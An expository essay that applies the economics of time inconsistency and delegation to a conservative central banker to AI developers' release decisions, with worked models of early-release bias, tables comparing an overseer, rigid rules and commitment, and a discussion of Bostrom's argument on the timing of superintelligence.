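# Delegating AI Release Decisions to a Stricter Overseer: Time Inconsistency, Reputation and the Design of Release Gates

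## Why a developer may release earlier than it promised

An AI release decision is a company's choice of when, to whom and in what form to make a system available. Companies that build the most capable systems usually test them first, and many publish a safety framework, a policy on which tests and safeguards a system needs before the company continues training or releases it. A company can write such a policy in good faith and still prefer to release sooner than the policy allows when the time comes. Economists have studied this kind of reversal since the 1970s, mostly in governments and central banks, and one remedy they proposed is delegation. For AI, the company that builds the system and gains from its release (the developer) would hand the decision to another person or body (the overseer) that gives more weight to the risks.

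### What the developer decides

Release comes in degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, running from fully closed systems through staged, hosted and cloud access to downloadable and fully open ones. Four points along that range matter most for testing:

- internal use, where only the developer's own staff run the system;
- limited access, where selected customers, researchers or security teams use it on the developer's servers;
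- general access, where anyone who signs up can use it, still on the developer's servers;
- open weights, where the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run the system on their own machines.

Releasing open weights is the hardest step to undo. While a system stays behind an interface that the developer controls, the developer can monitor use and revoke access, an arrangement that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls "structured access". Publishing the weights removes most of that control, but it doesn't mean everyone can use the system. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release from access, meaning what people need in practice to use what a developer has released. They estimate that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least $200,000 worth of processors.

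In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a limited group and widens it as evidence comes in. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), this gives the developer time to look for problems and means that any flaw harms fewer people. Each expansion can have its own release gate, a point at which the developer needs someone's approval to continue.

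More testing lets a developer find flaws while they are still easy to fix. A delay can also give other people time to prepare. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use this case in *The Oracle's Gambit* to argue for giving defenders access first. Delay alone may do little to reduce risk. In the simulations of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), rules that moved computing power into safety research early lowered the probability of catastrophe under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. One family of these rules lowered it by 15 to 71 percentage points. Rules that only delayed development, and did so at a late stage, brought no such reduction.

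But while the developer waits, it loses revenue and users go without the system. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models open-weight release, treats this as a fixed loss for each year of delay. Landolt and colleagues weigh a similar loss against the defenders' gain, and find that giving defenders a limited head start is better than either releasing the model to everyone immediately or withholding it from everyone. They also point out that existing safety frameworks determine whether to deploy a model but not when. Their own answer on timing relies on the questionable assumption that the developer can commit in advance to how long the head start will last.

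### Three causes of early release

A developer may cut testing short because the harm falls on others, because it fears its rivals, or because its best choice has changed since it made the promise. People often confuse these reasons, but they have different remedies.

A developer tests too little when its system harms people whose losses it does not bear. Economists call such harm an externality. For example, if a new system makes telephone fraud cheaper, the victims are not the developer's customers, and the developer does not bear their losses. It would test too little even if it had never promised anything. The remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm, through liability or a tax, or to set a safety standard by law. An overseer chosen by the developer would help little, because a developer that ignores the victims has no reason to pick someone who would consider them.

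Even a developer that cares about safety may release early because it fears its rivals. Two companies might each be glad to test for six months if the other did the same, yet each might release in month four because it expects the other to take the market. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models such a race and finds a range of conditions in which each company benefits from acting unsafely, although all of them would be better off if they all acted safely. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes the current level of pressure from commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China as having few precedents outside wartime. That historical judgement is hard to test, but it is plausible that the pressure is unusually strong. An agreement helps if it covers the rivals together and carries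 sanctions for breaking it, whereas a company that binds only itself may lose the market.

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the planner's best choice at the time of announcement but no longer is when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen even if the developer has no rivals and early release would harm no one. Suppose a developer sincerely promises six months of testing, and customers sign up because of that promise. By month four the developer has the contracts, and the last two months of testing look like pure delay. A developer with discretion can then release early, because it decides each release on the day and is not bound by what it said earlier. The remedy is to commit the developer in advance to a release rule or to delegate the decision to an overseer who does not feel the same temptation.

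A developer can have a reason to release earlier than it promised even if it has no competitors and pays in full for any damage its system does. Suppose, as an invented example, that three months of testing are clearly worthwhile and the developer is deciding whether to add a fourth. The fourth month would cost 5 million dollars in lost revenue and prevent 3 million in damage. It would also make the system more reliable, and customers who expect that reliability will pay 4 million more in contracts they sign before release. Before the contracts are signed, the extra month is worth 7 million to the developer, so the developer promises it. After signing, the developer keeps the 4 million whether or not it does the extra testing, so the month is worth only 3 million and the developer skips it. Customers who foresee this won't offer the extra 4 million, which leaves the developer 2 million worse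 off than if it had been able to bind itself. Third parties lose nothing, because the developer pays for the damage.

### Kydland and Prescott's argument

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the problem its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They describe a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. Nobody would build there if the government were certain never to put up dams and levees. But people know that once houses are there, protecting them will be sensible and the government will therefore do it. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. The government acts reasonably at each point, given the situation it faces at the time.

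Their main case was inflation. Unions and employers set wages in advance, on the basis of the inflation they expect. If inflation then turns out higher, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire, and unemployment falls below its normal rate $u^*$:

$$u = u^* - \alpha(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly a surprise moves unemployment. The government would like no inflation, and it would also like unemployment somewhat below normal, at $ku^*$ with $k$ less than 1. The Nobel Prize's *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for the prize the two men won that year, uses the form that later became usual, in which the government tries to make this loss as small as possible:

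$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u - ku^*)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\pi^2$$

The weight $\gamma$ says how much the government minds inflation. Once wages are fixed, $\pi^e$ is just a number, and a little extra inflation buys a little less unemployment. The government goes on buying until $\gamma\pi = \alpha(u - ku^*)$. Wage-setters can do the same sum, however. They expect exactly this inflation and build it into wages, the surprise vanishes, unemployment returns to $u^*$, and what remains is

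$$\pi = \frac{\alpha(1-k)u^*}{\gamma}$$

Suppose normal unemployment is 6 per cent and the government's target is 4 per cent, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. Inflation is then 4 per cent and unemployment is 6 per cent. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would also have 6 per cent unemployment. Doubling $\gamma$ halves inflation without raising unemployment. This result is the basis for the later proposal to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

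The government in Kydland and Prescott's model weighs the whole future correctly and wants only what its citizens want, so, as they stress, short-sightedness plays no part. The problem is that it cannot make its later self count the effect that expected policy has on people's decisions today. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, reduces the problem to two conditions: expectations about later policy must shape what private people do now, and what they do must affect others. The second condition is a kind of external effect too, which is one reason people confuse the causes. But this effect arises from the choices of the wage-setters or the house-builders, and it does damage even under a government that counts everybody's losses in full.

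Kydland and Prescott mention that a dominant firm faces the same paradox as a government, and the Nobel Prize paper describes the case of a monopolist selling a durable good. The seller wants buyers to believe that the price will stay high, but after the most eager buyers have paid, it gains by cutting the price for the rest. Buyers foresee this and wait, so the monopolist has to compete with the lower prices they expect it to charge later.

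A commitment can allow for different circumstances. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) contrasts a flat ban on flood relief with a rule that pays every victim up to 10 per cent of the value of the damaged property. The second rule provides relief after a flood but sets its terms beforehand. A release rule could likewise set in advance which test results shorten the wait and which extend it.

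### Why central banks became the standard case

Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules written into law, with a delay of perhaps two years before any change took effect. But a fixed rate of inflation or a fixed exchange rate leaves a government unable to respond when oil prices jump, and the resulting swings in output can do more harm than the inflation the rule was meant to prevent. A rule that covered every such event would be too long to write. This problem led economists towards delegation, which leaves the decision open but gives it to somebody who has less reason to let inflation rise.

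Monetary policy suited delegation unusually well because the temptation recurs, a government can state the goal in a sentence, and anyone can look up the inflation rate afterwards. From the early 1990s New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom, among others, gave their central banks more independence, and the Nobel Prize paper traces these reforms to the research that Kydland and Prescott began. Politicians who know they cannot resist the temptation create an institution that can, an arrangement that Kovner (2026), in *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money*, compares to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast.

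Kovner, research director at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, and Kohn (2026), in a lecture for a Bank of Japan conference, both attribute the temptation to elections. This popular version of the argument differs from the 1977 one, in which the government faces no election and has no selfish aim. Both forces probably affect real governments, which makes central banks a less pure example than textbooks suggest. Delegation also has to be maintained. In his lecture, Kohn mainly warned that threats to the Federal Reserve's independence had reached levels not seen since 1951.

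### From wages to release dates

Extending the argument from governments to AI developers rests on logic rather than data. In place of wage-setters, several groups act on the testing they expect. Customers rebuild their software around a system they believe will be reliable. Regulators hold off on drafting a rule because the industry seems careful, and investors pay a share price that assumes few lawsuits. Safety researchers turn down other jobs to join. The developer gains from these decisions before release day, so the only remaining benefit of the last weeks of testing is to prevent failures. If that benefit is worth less to the developer than releasing sooner, it does better by releasing early.

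Releasing early benefits the developer only while others don't expect it. Customers who have seen it happen keep a second supplier, regulators write the rule after all, and researchers ask for more money or go elsewhere. The developer keeps releasing early because on the day that is still its best choice, but it now gains nothing by doing so. This expected average earliness is the early-release bias, and it corresponds to the 4 per cent inflation in the example above.

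The bias towards early release should be larger the more outsiders stake before release and the longer they need to withdraw it. Customers on a monthly subscription can leave after one bad launch, so the developer gains little by breaking a promise to them. Investors in a private company cannot sell so easily, and a legislature may need years to return to a subject it has dropped. The developer is therefore probably most tempted to break its promises to groups like these.

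A developer that expects to make many more promises has a reputation to lose, and Stokey notes that reputation can sometimes substitute for a binding rule. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that companies cannot credibly promise to keep up safety standards without outside enforcement. Outside enforcement can still make such promises credible. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it. In the model, suitable safety standards on both firms act as a commitment device and yield a safer and better-performing product than no regulation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the twelve developer policies it examined lack clear, binding commitments to halt development when safeguards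 fall short, which leaves the decision to the developer's discretion.

### Present bias and honest changes of mind

Two other things look like time inconsistency from outside. One is present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate rewards. Baddeley (2019), in *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy*, calls this inconsistency within a person, in contrast to Kydland and Prescott's inconsistency between people. In the usual formula, the value of a reward $t$ periods away is multiplied by $\beta\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor and $\beta$, when it is below 1, further reduces the weight of all future rewards. Suppose that release on a given day is worth 10 and release after another month of testing is worth 12, with $\beta = 0.7$ and $\delta$ close to 1. Half a year earlier, the two options count for about 7 and 8.4, so the developer plans to wait. When the day comes,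 they count for 10 and about 8.4, so it releases.

If nobody else knew about the promise, a present-biased developer would still break it, but Kydland and Prescott's developer would have no new reason to, because nobody would have acted on it. Binding helps in both cases, but people with present bias may not ask for it. Baddeley describes "naïve" types, who believe their own $\beta$ is 1 and so see no need to bind themselves, and "resolute" types, who know they are biased and bind themselves in advance. Present bias can also add to the problem Kydland and Prescott describe. In Baddeley's model, policymakers with present bias can sustain only a narrower range of inflation targets than those without it.

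Changing a release plan in response to new evidence is also not time inconsistency, though it can look like it. Kydland and Prescott deal with uncertainty by treating a plan as a set of responses to what the planner may observe. A developer that plans six months of testing, or three if outside testers find nothing serious, keeps to its plan by releasing after three clean months. An early release is consistent if the developer would have written the exception into its promise at the start, when it still had customers and staff to win over. It would have included an exception for good test results, but not one for releasing early once the contracts were signed.

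Outsiders will often struggle to apply this test because the developer holds the evidence. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* observes that people gain the expertise needed to judge the most advanced systems by building them, so that expertise is concentrated among developers, who largely certify themselves. A customer who sees a system released in month four may be unable to tell whether the results were good or the developer just had no further use for the promise.

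## A model of early release and a stricter overseer

The economist Kenneth Rogoff showed in the 1980s why a central banker should not care only about inflation, even though doubling the government's dislike of inflation in the inflation example halved inflation and left unemployment unchanged. The same reasoning suggests that an overseer of AI releases should not refuse every early release, and Rogoff's model offers a way to think about how strict the overseer should be.

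### A game without shocks

A simpler model comes from the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon, and Baddeley restates it. People form their expectations of inflation, and then the government chooses inflation $\pi$ once. Its loss is

$$z = \tfrac{a}{2}\pi^2 - b(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $a$ measures the harm from inflation and $b$ the gain from each point of inflation that people did not expect. The government takes $\pi^e$ as given and raises inflation until $a\pi = b$.

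Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1. If people expect no inflation and the government delivers none, its loss is 0. If the government surprises them instead, its best choice is inflation of 1, and its loss is −0.5, a gain. Once people foresee this, they expect inflation of 1. The government's best choice is still 1, but its loss is now 0.5.

In this game, a stricter delegate lowers inflation without making anything else worse. A delegate with a larger weight $A$ in place of $a$ chooses inflation of $b/A$, which falls towards zero as $A$ grows. If $b$ never changes, the ideal delegate is infinitely strict, which amounts to a ban on inflation.

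### Rogoff's central banker

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) added shocks to the economy, such as a jump in oil prices. A central bank can soften the effect of such a shock on employment by letting inflation move for a while. In the model, society appoints a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on stable inflation relative to stable employment. Average inflation falls because the public knows the banker has less to gain from surprise inflation. But the banker also holds inflation down when a shock hits, so employment swings more than society would like.

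Rogoff found that the ideal central banker places a large but finite weight on inflation. The subtitle of his 1983 working-paper version, *Inflation Gains Versus Stabilization Costs*, fairly summarizes the trade-off.

### The same model with release dates

No published paper appears to apply Rogoff's model to AI releases. The adaptation below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let $x$ be how much earlier the developer releases than a sound testing plan would have it, so that $x = 0$ means release on the planned date and a negative $x$ means release after it. Events happen in this order:

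1. Customers, investors and regulators form an expectation $x^e$ of how early the release will be, and act on it.
2. A shock $\varepsilon$ changes the developer's position. It averages zero and has variance $s^2$. A positive shock is good luck, such as a rival's product failing. A negative one is bad luck, such as a large customer leaving.
3. The developer sees the shock and chooses $x$.

Only earliness that others did not expect improves the developer's position, which ends up at $x - x^e + \varepsilon$. The developer would like it to be $k$, an advantage over where a fully expected release would leave it. Its loss is

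$$L = wx^2 + (x - x^e + \varepsilon - k)^2$$

The first term is the harm from departing from the testing plan, multiplied by the developer's risk weight $w$. The second term grows as the developer's position moves away from the one it wants.

A developer with discretion takes $x^e$ as given and chooses the $x$ that makes this loss smallest, which requires $wx + (x - x^e + \varepsilon - k) = 0$, or

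$$x = \frac{x^e + k - \varepsilon}{1 + w}$$

Outsiders know how the developer decides, and they know that the shock averages zero. Their expectation is therefore right on average only if $x^e = (x^e + k)/(1+w)$, and so $x^e = k/w$. Putting this back into the equation gives

$$x = \frac{k}{w} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1+w}$$

The term $k/w$ is the early-release bias, and $-\varepsilon/(1+w)$ is the response to shocks. The developer releases somewhat sooner after bad luck and later after good luck, so the shock affects both its testing and its market position. This response is useful by the developer's own standards.

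Now suppose an overseer with risk weight $v$ makes the decision. The overseer has the same objective as the developer, with $v$ in place of $w$, so the release comes at $x = k/v - \varepsilon/(1+v)$. A larger $v$ shrinks both the bias and the useful response to the shock. The model assumes that the overseer sees the shock as clearly as the developer does and that nobody can override the ruling, but neither assumption is safe in a real company.

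The developer still judges the outcome by its own weight $w$. Its average loss is

$$E[L] = k^2 + \frac{wk^2}{v^2} + s^2\,\frac{w + v^2}{(1+v)^2}$$

Here $k^2$ is the loss from never getting the advantage on average, which no arrangement can remove. The middle term is the cost of the bias, and the last is the cost of shocks. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives the condition for the best overseer:

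$$\frac{s^2(v - w)}{(1+v)^3} = \frac{wk^2}{v^3}$$

The left side is the loss from a poorer response to shocks when strictness increases slightly, and the right side is the gain from a smaller bias. When $v = w$, the left side is zero. The developer was already responding to shocks in the way it thought best, so a small departure causes almost no loss, while the bias starts to fall at once. The best $v$ is therefore above $w$. As $v$ becomes very large, the gain falls in proportion to $1/v^3$ but the loss only in proportion to $1/v^2$. Beyond some point the loss exceeds the gain, so the best $v$ is finite.

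### Four ways of deciding

When $w$, $k$ and $s^2$ all equal 1, the best overseer has a risk weight of about 3.24, compared with the developer's 1. The table compares this overseer with discretion, with a rigid rule that always sets $x = 0$, and with full commitment, in which the developer binds itself in advance to the response $x = -\varepsilon/(1+w)$.

| Arrangement | Average earliness | Loss from bias | Loss from shocks | Total loss |
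|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Rigid rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Best overseer | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.73 |
| Full commitment | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Each total includes a loss of 1 for the missed advantage, and the overseer's figures are rounded. The overseer closes about three quarters of the gap between discretion and full commitment, and the rigid rule closes half. Full commitment is best, but it requires a promise that covers every shock in advance. Even with the best overseer, release is slightly early, as outsiders expect.

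The losses are measured on the developer's own scale, so even a developer with no concern for anyone else would gain by delegating the decision. But it would not choose an overseer strict enough for the public. If the public gave harm a weight of 2 and otherwise shared the developer's aims, it would prefer an overseer with a $v$ of about 5.35, while the developer would still appoint one with a $v$ of 3.24.

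An overseer can also have the same risk weight as the developer, $v = w$, but no wish for the extra advantage $k$. The release then comes at $x = -\varepsilon/(1+w)$, and the loss is 1.5, the same as under full commitment. In the model, an overseer with no stake in sales does better than one who wants the sales but worries more about harm. A contract that fines the overseer for early release can have the same effect. This suggests that how a company pays its overseer may matter as much as how cautious that person is.

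### How the best overseer changes with temptation and shocks

The best $v$ depends on how large an advantage the developer wants and how large the shocks are. In the next table, $w$ stays at 1.

| $k$ | $s^2$ | Best $v$ | Discretion | Rigid rule | Best overseer | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.24 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.73 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.98 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 4.86 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.89 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
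| 1 | 4 | 1.89 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.47 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 6.98 | 2.13 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

A developer under greater temptation needs a stricter overseer. When $k$ rises to 2, the best $v$ more than doubles, and the rigid rule performs almost as well as the best overseer because most of the avoidable loss comes from the bias. With larger shocks, the best overseer is more lenient. When $s^2$ rises to 4, a rigid rule is worse than leaving the decision to the developer, and so is any overseer with a $v$ above about 5.6.

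For a given $w$, the best $v$ depends only on the ratio $k^2/s^2$, which is why the same values appear twice. A company in a fast-moving market probably faces both a strong temptation and large shocks, which have opposite effects on how strict the overseer should be. Nobody has measured either for an AI developer, so the model supports some extra strictness, but we can't use it to work out how much.

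### Whether the gain comes from surprise

The case for delegation depends on the assumption that early release benefits the developer only when others don't expect it. This is plausible for customers and regulators who act before release, but much less plausible when developers are racing each other. A company that reaches the market two months before its rival earns two months of revenue even if everyone expected it to.

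To see how much this matters, suppose only a share $\theta$ of the gain disappears when others expect the early release, so that the loss becomes

$$wx^2 + (x - \theta x^e + \varepsilon - k)^2$$

With $w$, $k$ and $s^2$ again at 1, the best $v$ is 3.24 when $\theta$ is 1 and about 1.5 when $\theta$ is one half. When $\theta$ is zero, the best $v$ equals $w$. Releasing early is then good for the developer, there is no time inconsistency, and a stricter overseer only makes the developer worse off. The public may still want a later release, but it can't expect the developer to arrange one.

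Most formal work on AI release traces the problem to rivalry and harm to others. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, competing firms improve quality by developing for longer but gain a first-mover advantage by releasing sooner. Early release harms people outside the firms, and every firm releases before the date that is best for society. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) also trace the problem to harm that firms do not bear. They model many industries adopting a risky new technology while society learns how harmful it is, and find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the possible damage grows in line with the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly.

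A regulator can have a commitment problem of its own. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) asks whether a regulator would carry out its announced policy after seeing what the developer has done. A developer that doubts this might stop or continue its work just to change the rules it will face later. The paper compares this to the problem of a durable-goods seller whose buyers wait for a lower price. It calls a policy time-consistent if, after any sequence of decisions by the developer, the regulator has no clearly better way to continue. An adaptive limit on how fast the technology may advance is the only policy that meets both this condition and the paper's requirement of robustness. Unlike Rogoff's remedy, it doesn't need a regulator with unusual preferences. It may suit governments better for that reason, since a legislature can replace a strict official more easily than a company can replace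 its regulator.

It also matters which companies the rules cover. Laufer and colleagues find that weak safety rules can reduce safety if they cover only the specialist firms that adapt a general-purpose system and not the company that builds it.

### Catastrophic harm

If harm is $wx^2$, a release slightly ahead of plan does almost no damage, and a release twice as far ahead does four times as much. Some harms from AI may follow this pattern, such as errors that become steadily rarer with extra testing. Catastrophes do not, because the last month of testing may change nothing in most cases and prevent a disaster in a few.

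Rare disasters also weaken the assumption that the developer would choose the right overseer for itself. Suppose releasing a month early adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs 10 billion dollars. The expected cost is 10 million dollars. But a company worth 1 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most 1 million. Its $w$ will be far too low for accidents of this size, even if the law makes it fully liable, and it has no experience of such accidents to help it correct $w$.

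Rogoff made a related point about AI in 2026, after the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He accepted that regulators will make some rules too restrictive, but argued that they can correct those errors, whereas the consequences of rushing may be permanent. The 1985 model has no such asymmetry, because society gets another chance in each round of wage-setting. If the harm from releasing too early is irreversible, the best overseer is stricter than the formula implies. But Rogoff seems too confident that people correct excessive rules, since those who would have benefited from an earlier release often don't know it.

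The term $wx^2$ also counts a release one month late as just as harmful as a release one month early. This makes sense for inflation, because falling prices also do damage. For AI it means that an overseer with a very high $v$ insists on the planned date, which isn't what people usually mean by caution. If the overseer instead prefers a date $d$ later than the plan, average earliness becomes $k/v - d$. A modest preference for delay can cancel the early-release bias exactly, and a larger one makes releases late on average.

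### Measuring how early a release is

Statistical offices publish the inflation rate every month, but nobody publishes $x$, because it depends on the date that a sound testing plan would have set, which depends on what the tests find. The announced date is easy to observe but is a poor substitute, because a developer can announce a later date than it needs, or none at all.

Rogoff also meant his model to help choose among intermediate targets, such as the growth of the money supply, which a central bank can control more directly than its final goals. An overseer of AI releases would need similar targets, which could include the share of planned tests completed, the number of serious findings still open, and the days of access that outside testers have had. A developer can meet all of these with shallow tests, so meeting them would not guarantee a safe release.

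Measurement error also calls for a less strict overseer, because a stricter one acts more forcefully on a mistaken idea of the right date. Suppose the overseer's error about the date has a quarter of the variance of the shocks, and the developer makes no such error. With $w$, $k$ and $s^2$ at 1, the best $v$ falls from 3.24 to 2.5, and the loss rises from 1.73 to about 2.0. If the error is as large as the shocks, even the best overseer does worse than discretion.

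### Bostrom's argument that delay costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, can kill people too. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure ageing.

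In his simplest calculation, people now alive would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely and live about 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everybody with probability $p$, the launch still raises life expectancy as long as $(1-p) \times 1{,}400$ is more than 40, which is true for any $p$ below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

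Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), $p_0$ the risk of catastrophe today, and $r$ the rate at which research reduces it. The wait that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. Rearranging the formula shows that one should launch when the remaining risk has fallen to $(m_0 - m_1)/(m_0 + r)$, whatever it was to begin with. If research halves the risk every year, that point is 3.4 per cent. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, it is about 19 per cent, because waiting buys so little. Bostrom's reasoning would then favour a launch with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

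In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeats the calculation under several ways of valuing the future. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times he finds. Each column keeps the assumptions of the one before it and adds another: first that future life is discounted by 3 per cent a year, then that life after launch is twice as good, then that extra years are worth less to people who already have many.

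| Initial risk, and yearly reduction | Basic model | With discounting | With better life | With diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 50% a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% a year | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50%, not falling | none | never launch | none | none |

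When safety research is fast, the best delay is short under each of the assumptions about how people value the future. When it is slow, a modest change in those assumptions switches the best choice from launching immediately to waiting for decades or never launching. The case for a short delay therefore depends mainly on fast progress in safety research, and the rate of that progress is unknown.

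Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only people alive today. He leaves future generations to later work and denies that the calculation supports any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks these disclaimers are not enough. He objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, whom he cares about, and that most people want more than their own well-being. He expects the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a risk, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

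The objection about future people greatly lowers the acceptable risk at launch in Bostrom's model. If risk falls by a tenth each year, the acceptable level is about 19 per cent. It drops to 2 per cent or less if humanity's survival is worth ten times as much as the future lives of everyone now alive. Someone who gives future generations even moderate weight would therefore accept much longer delays than Bostrom suggests.

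His argument also applies to few releases. A month's delay would mean about 5 million more deaths if a system really could end ageing, but if a new model mainly writes better software, its users would wait a month longer for that software. An overseer could reasonably be very strict about releasing software-writing models and still accept that delaying a system that could end ageing would do terrible harm.

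Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks and months after a system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself, and to slow down as they solve the easier problems. Under these assumptions, he finds that the best policy is often to develop quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. A strict overseer would do the most good between development and wide release.

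Bostrom also models a decision-maker who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The initial risk could be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Each time research cuts the risk by a fifth, the system takes a new test, which it is more likely to fail if it is riskier. Under the best policy, the decision-maker launches soon if the system passes repeatedly and waits if it fails. This policy does better than any delay fixed in advance. Like Rogoff's shocks, these tests are a reason to prefer an overseer with judgement to a rigid rule, provided the overseer acts on the results.

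An overseer with that much freedom might never approve a release. Bostrom suggests that decision-makers could say "not today" each time the launch date arrives, like someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. This is present bias favouring delay. Repeated delay could occur even if no individual were inconsistent, since each new group of officials might have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

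## Rules that keep the delegation in force

The worked model of early release leaves out overrides, but whoever appoints an overseer can usually dismiss it, and will most want to when a release is awaiting approval. The economist Bennett McCallum raised this objection to central bank contracts in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that if a government cannot bind itself to low inflation, it cannot bind itself to leave the central bank alone either, so a contract between the two only relocates the problem.

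Suppose a developer promises customers a fourth month of testing but would save 2 million dollars by skipping it once they have signed. If the developer appoints an overseer to insist on the month, it can still save the 2 million by overruling the overseer after the signing. Customers therefore have no more reason to trust the overseer than the promise, unless overruling costs the developer more than 2 million dollars.

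McCallum also doubted that central banks always give in to the temptation. A central bank can see that surprises gain it nothing on average and choose not to attempt them. A developer could do the same, but its customers can't easily tell beforehand whether it will.

### What it costs to undo a delegation

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, turned the objection into a model. The government announces a penalty that the central banker will pay for inflation, and people set wages. The government may then change the penalty before the banker acts, at a cost of $\varphi$ times the square of the change. Rotondi (2000), in a reply with the same title, restates the formulas. Carried over to release dates, with the developer's risk weight $w$ and desired advantage $k$ both equal to 1 and no shocks, they give

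$$\text{early-release bias} = \frac{1}{1 + 4\varphi}$$

When changing the penalty is free, the bias is 1, as if there were no overseer. When $\varphi$ is 1, the bias is 0.2. In that case the developer announces a penalty a fifth larger than the ideal one, then cuts it by a third once customers have signed, and the customers expect this cut. The bias disappears completely only when the cost of changing the penalty is infinite.

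Jensen's result for repeated decisions implies that a partly secure delegation can undermine a promise the developer would otherwise have kept. If outsiders punish a broken promise by expecting early release next time, the developer in this example keeps its promise without an overseer as long as it gives the next release at least half the weight of the present one. With an overseer and $\varphi$ at 1, that threshold rises to 83 per cent. The developer has less to lose by breaking its promise because the arrangement it falls back on still works fairly well.

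The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, whom Rotondi quotes, replied that the institution needs to be hard to change only while existing contracts last. If a developer needs a year to amend its charter and its customers sign one-year contracts, the customers can renegotiate before the developer can remove the overseer. The delay doesn't protect people who commit themselves for longer, such as researchers who have given up another career.

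Rotondi himself replies that the overseer has a reputation too. In his version, the central banker announces an inflation target and tries to build a reputation for meeting it whatever the government does. Replacement costs that are high but not prohibitive can then be enough. Driffill and Rotondi later conclude in *Delegation of Monetary Policy* that delegation with such costs lets some economies sustain zero inflation when they could not do so without delegation.

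A delegation can also be worth having if it sometimes fails. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model a central bank that makes the best possible plan and abandons it with a constant, known probability. Suppose a developer binds itself to the full-commitment rule but breaks it with probability $q$. With $w$, $k$ and the variance of the shocks all at 1, its average loss is

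$$0.5 + \frac{2}{2-q}$$

This is 1.5 if the developer never breaks the rule, 1.55 if it breaks it one time in ten, and 1.83 if it breaks it half the time. Under discretion it is 2.5. McCallum's objection is therefore weaker than it seems, provided the failures are random. In practice, however, leadership is most likely to break the rule for the release with the most money at stake, which may also be the most dangerous one.

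### Why a secret mandate commits nobody

If outsiders cannot see who a developer's strict overseer is or what the mandate says, they expect the same release date whatever the developer does. With that expectation fixed, strictness only makes the response to events worse, so the developer does best to appoint an overseer who gives risk the same weight as the developer does. Outsiders can work this out, so the bias returns in full. The economist Michael Katz asked in 1991 more generally when a contract that others can't observe can still change how they behave.

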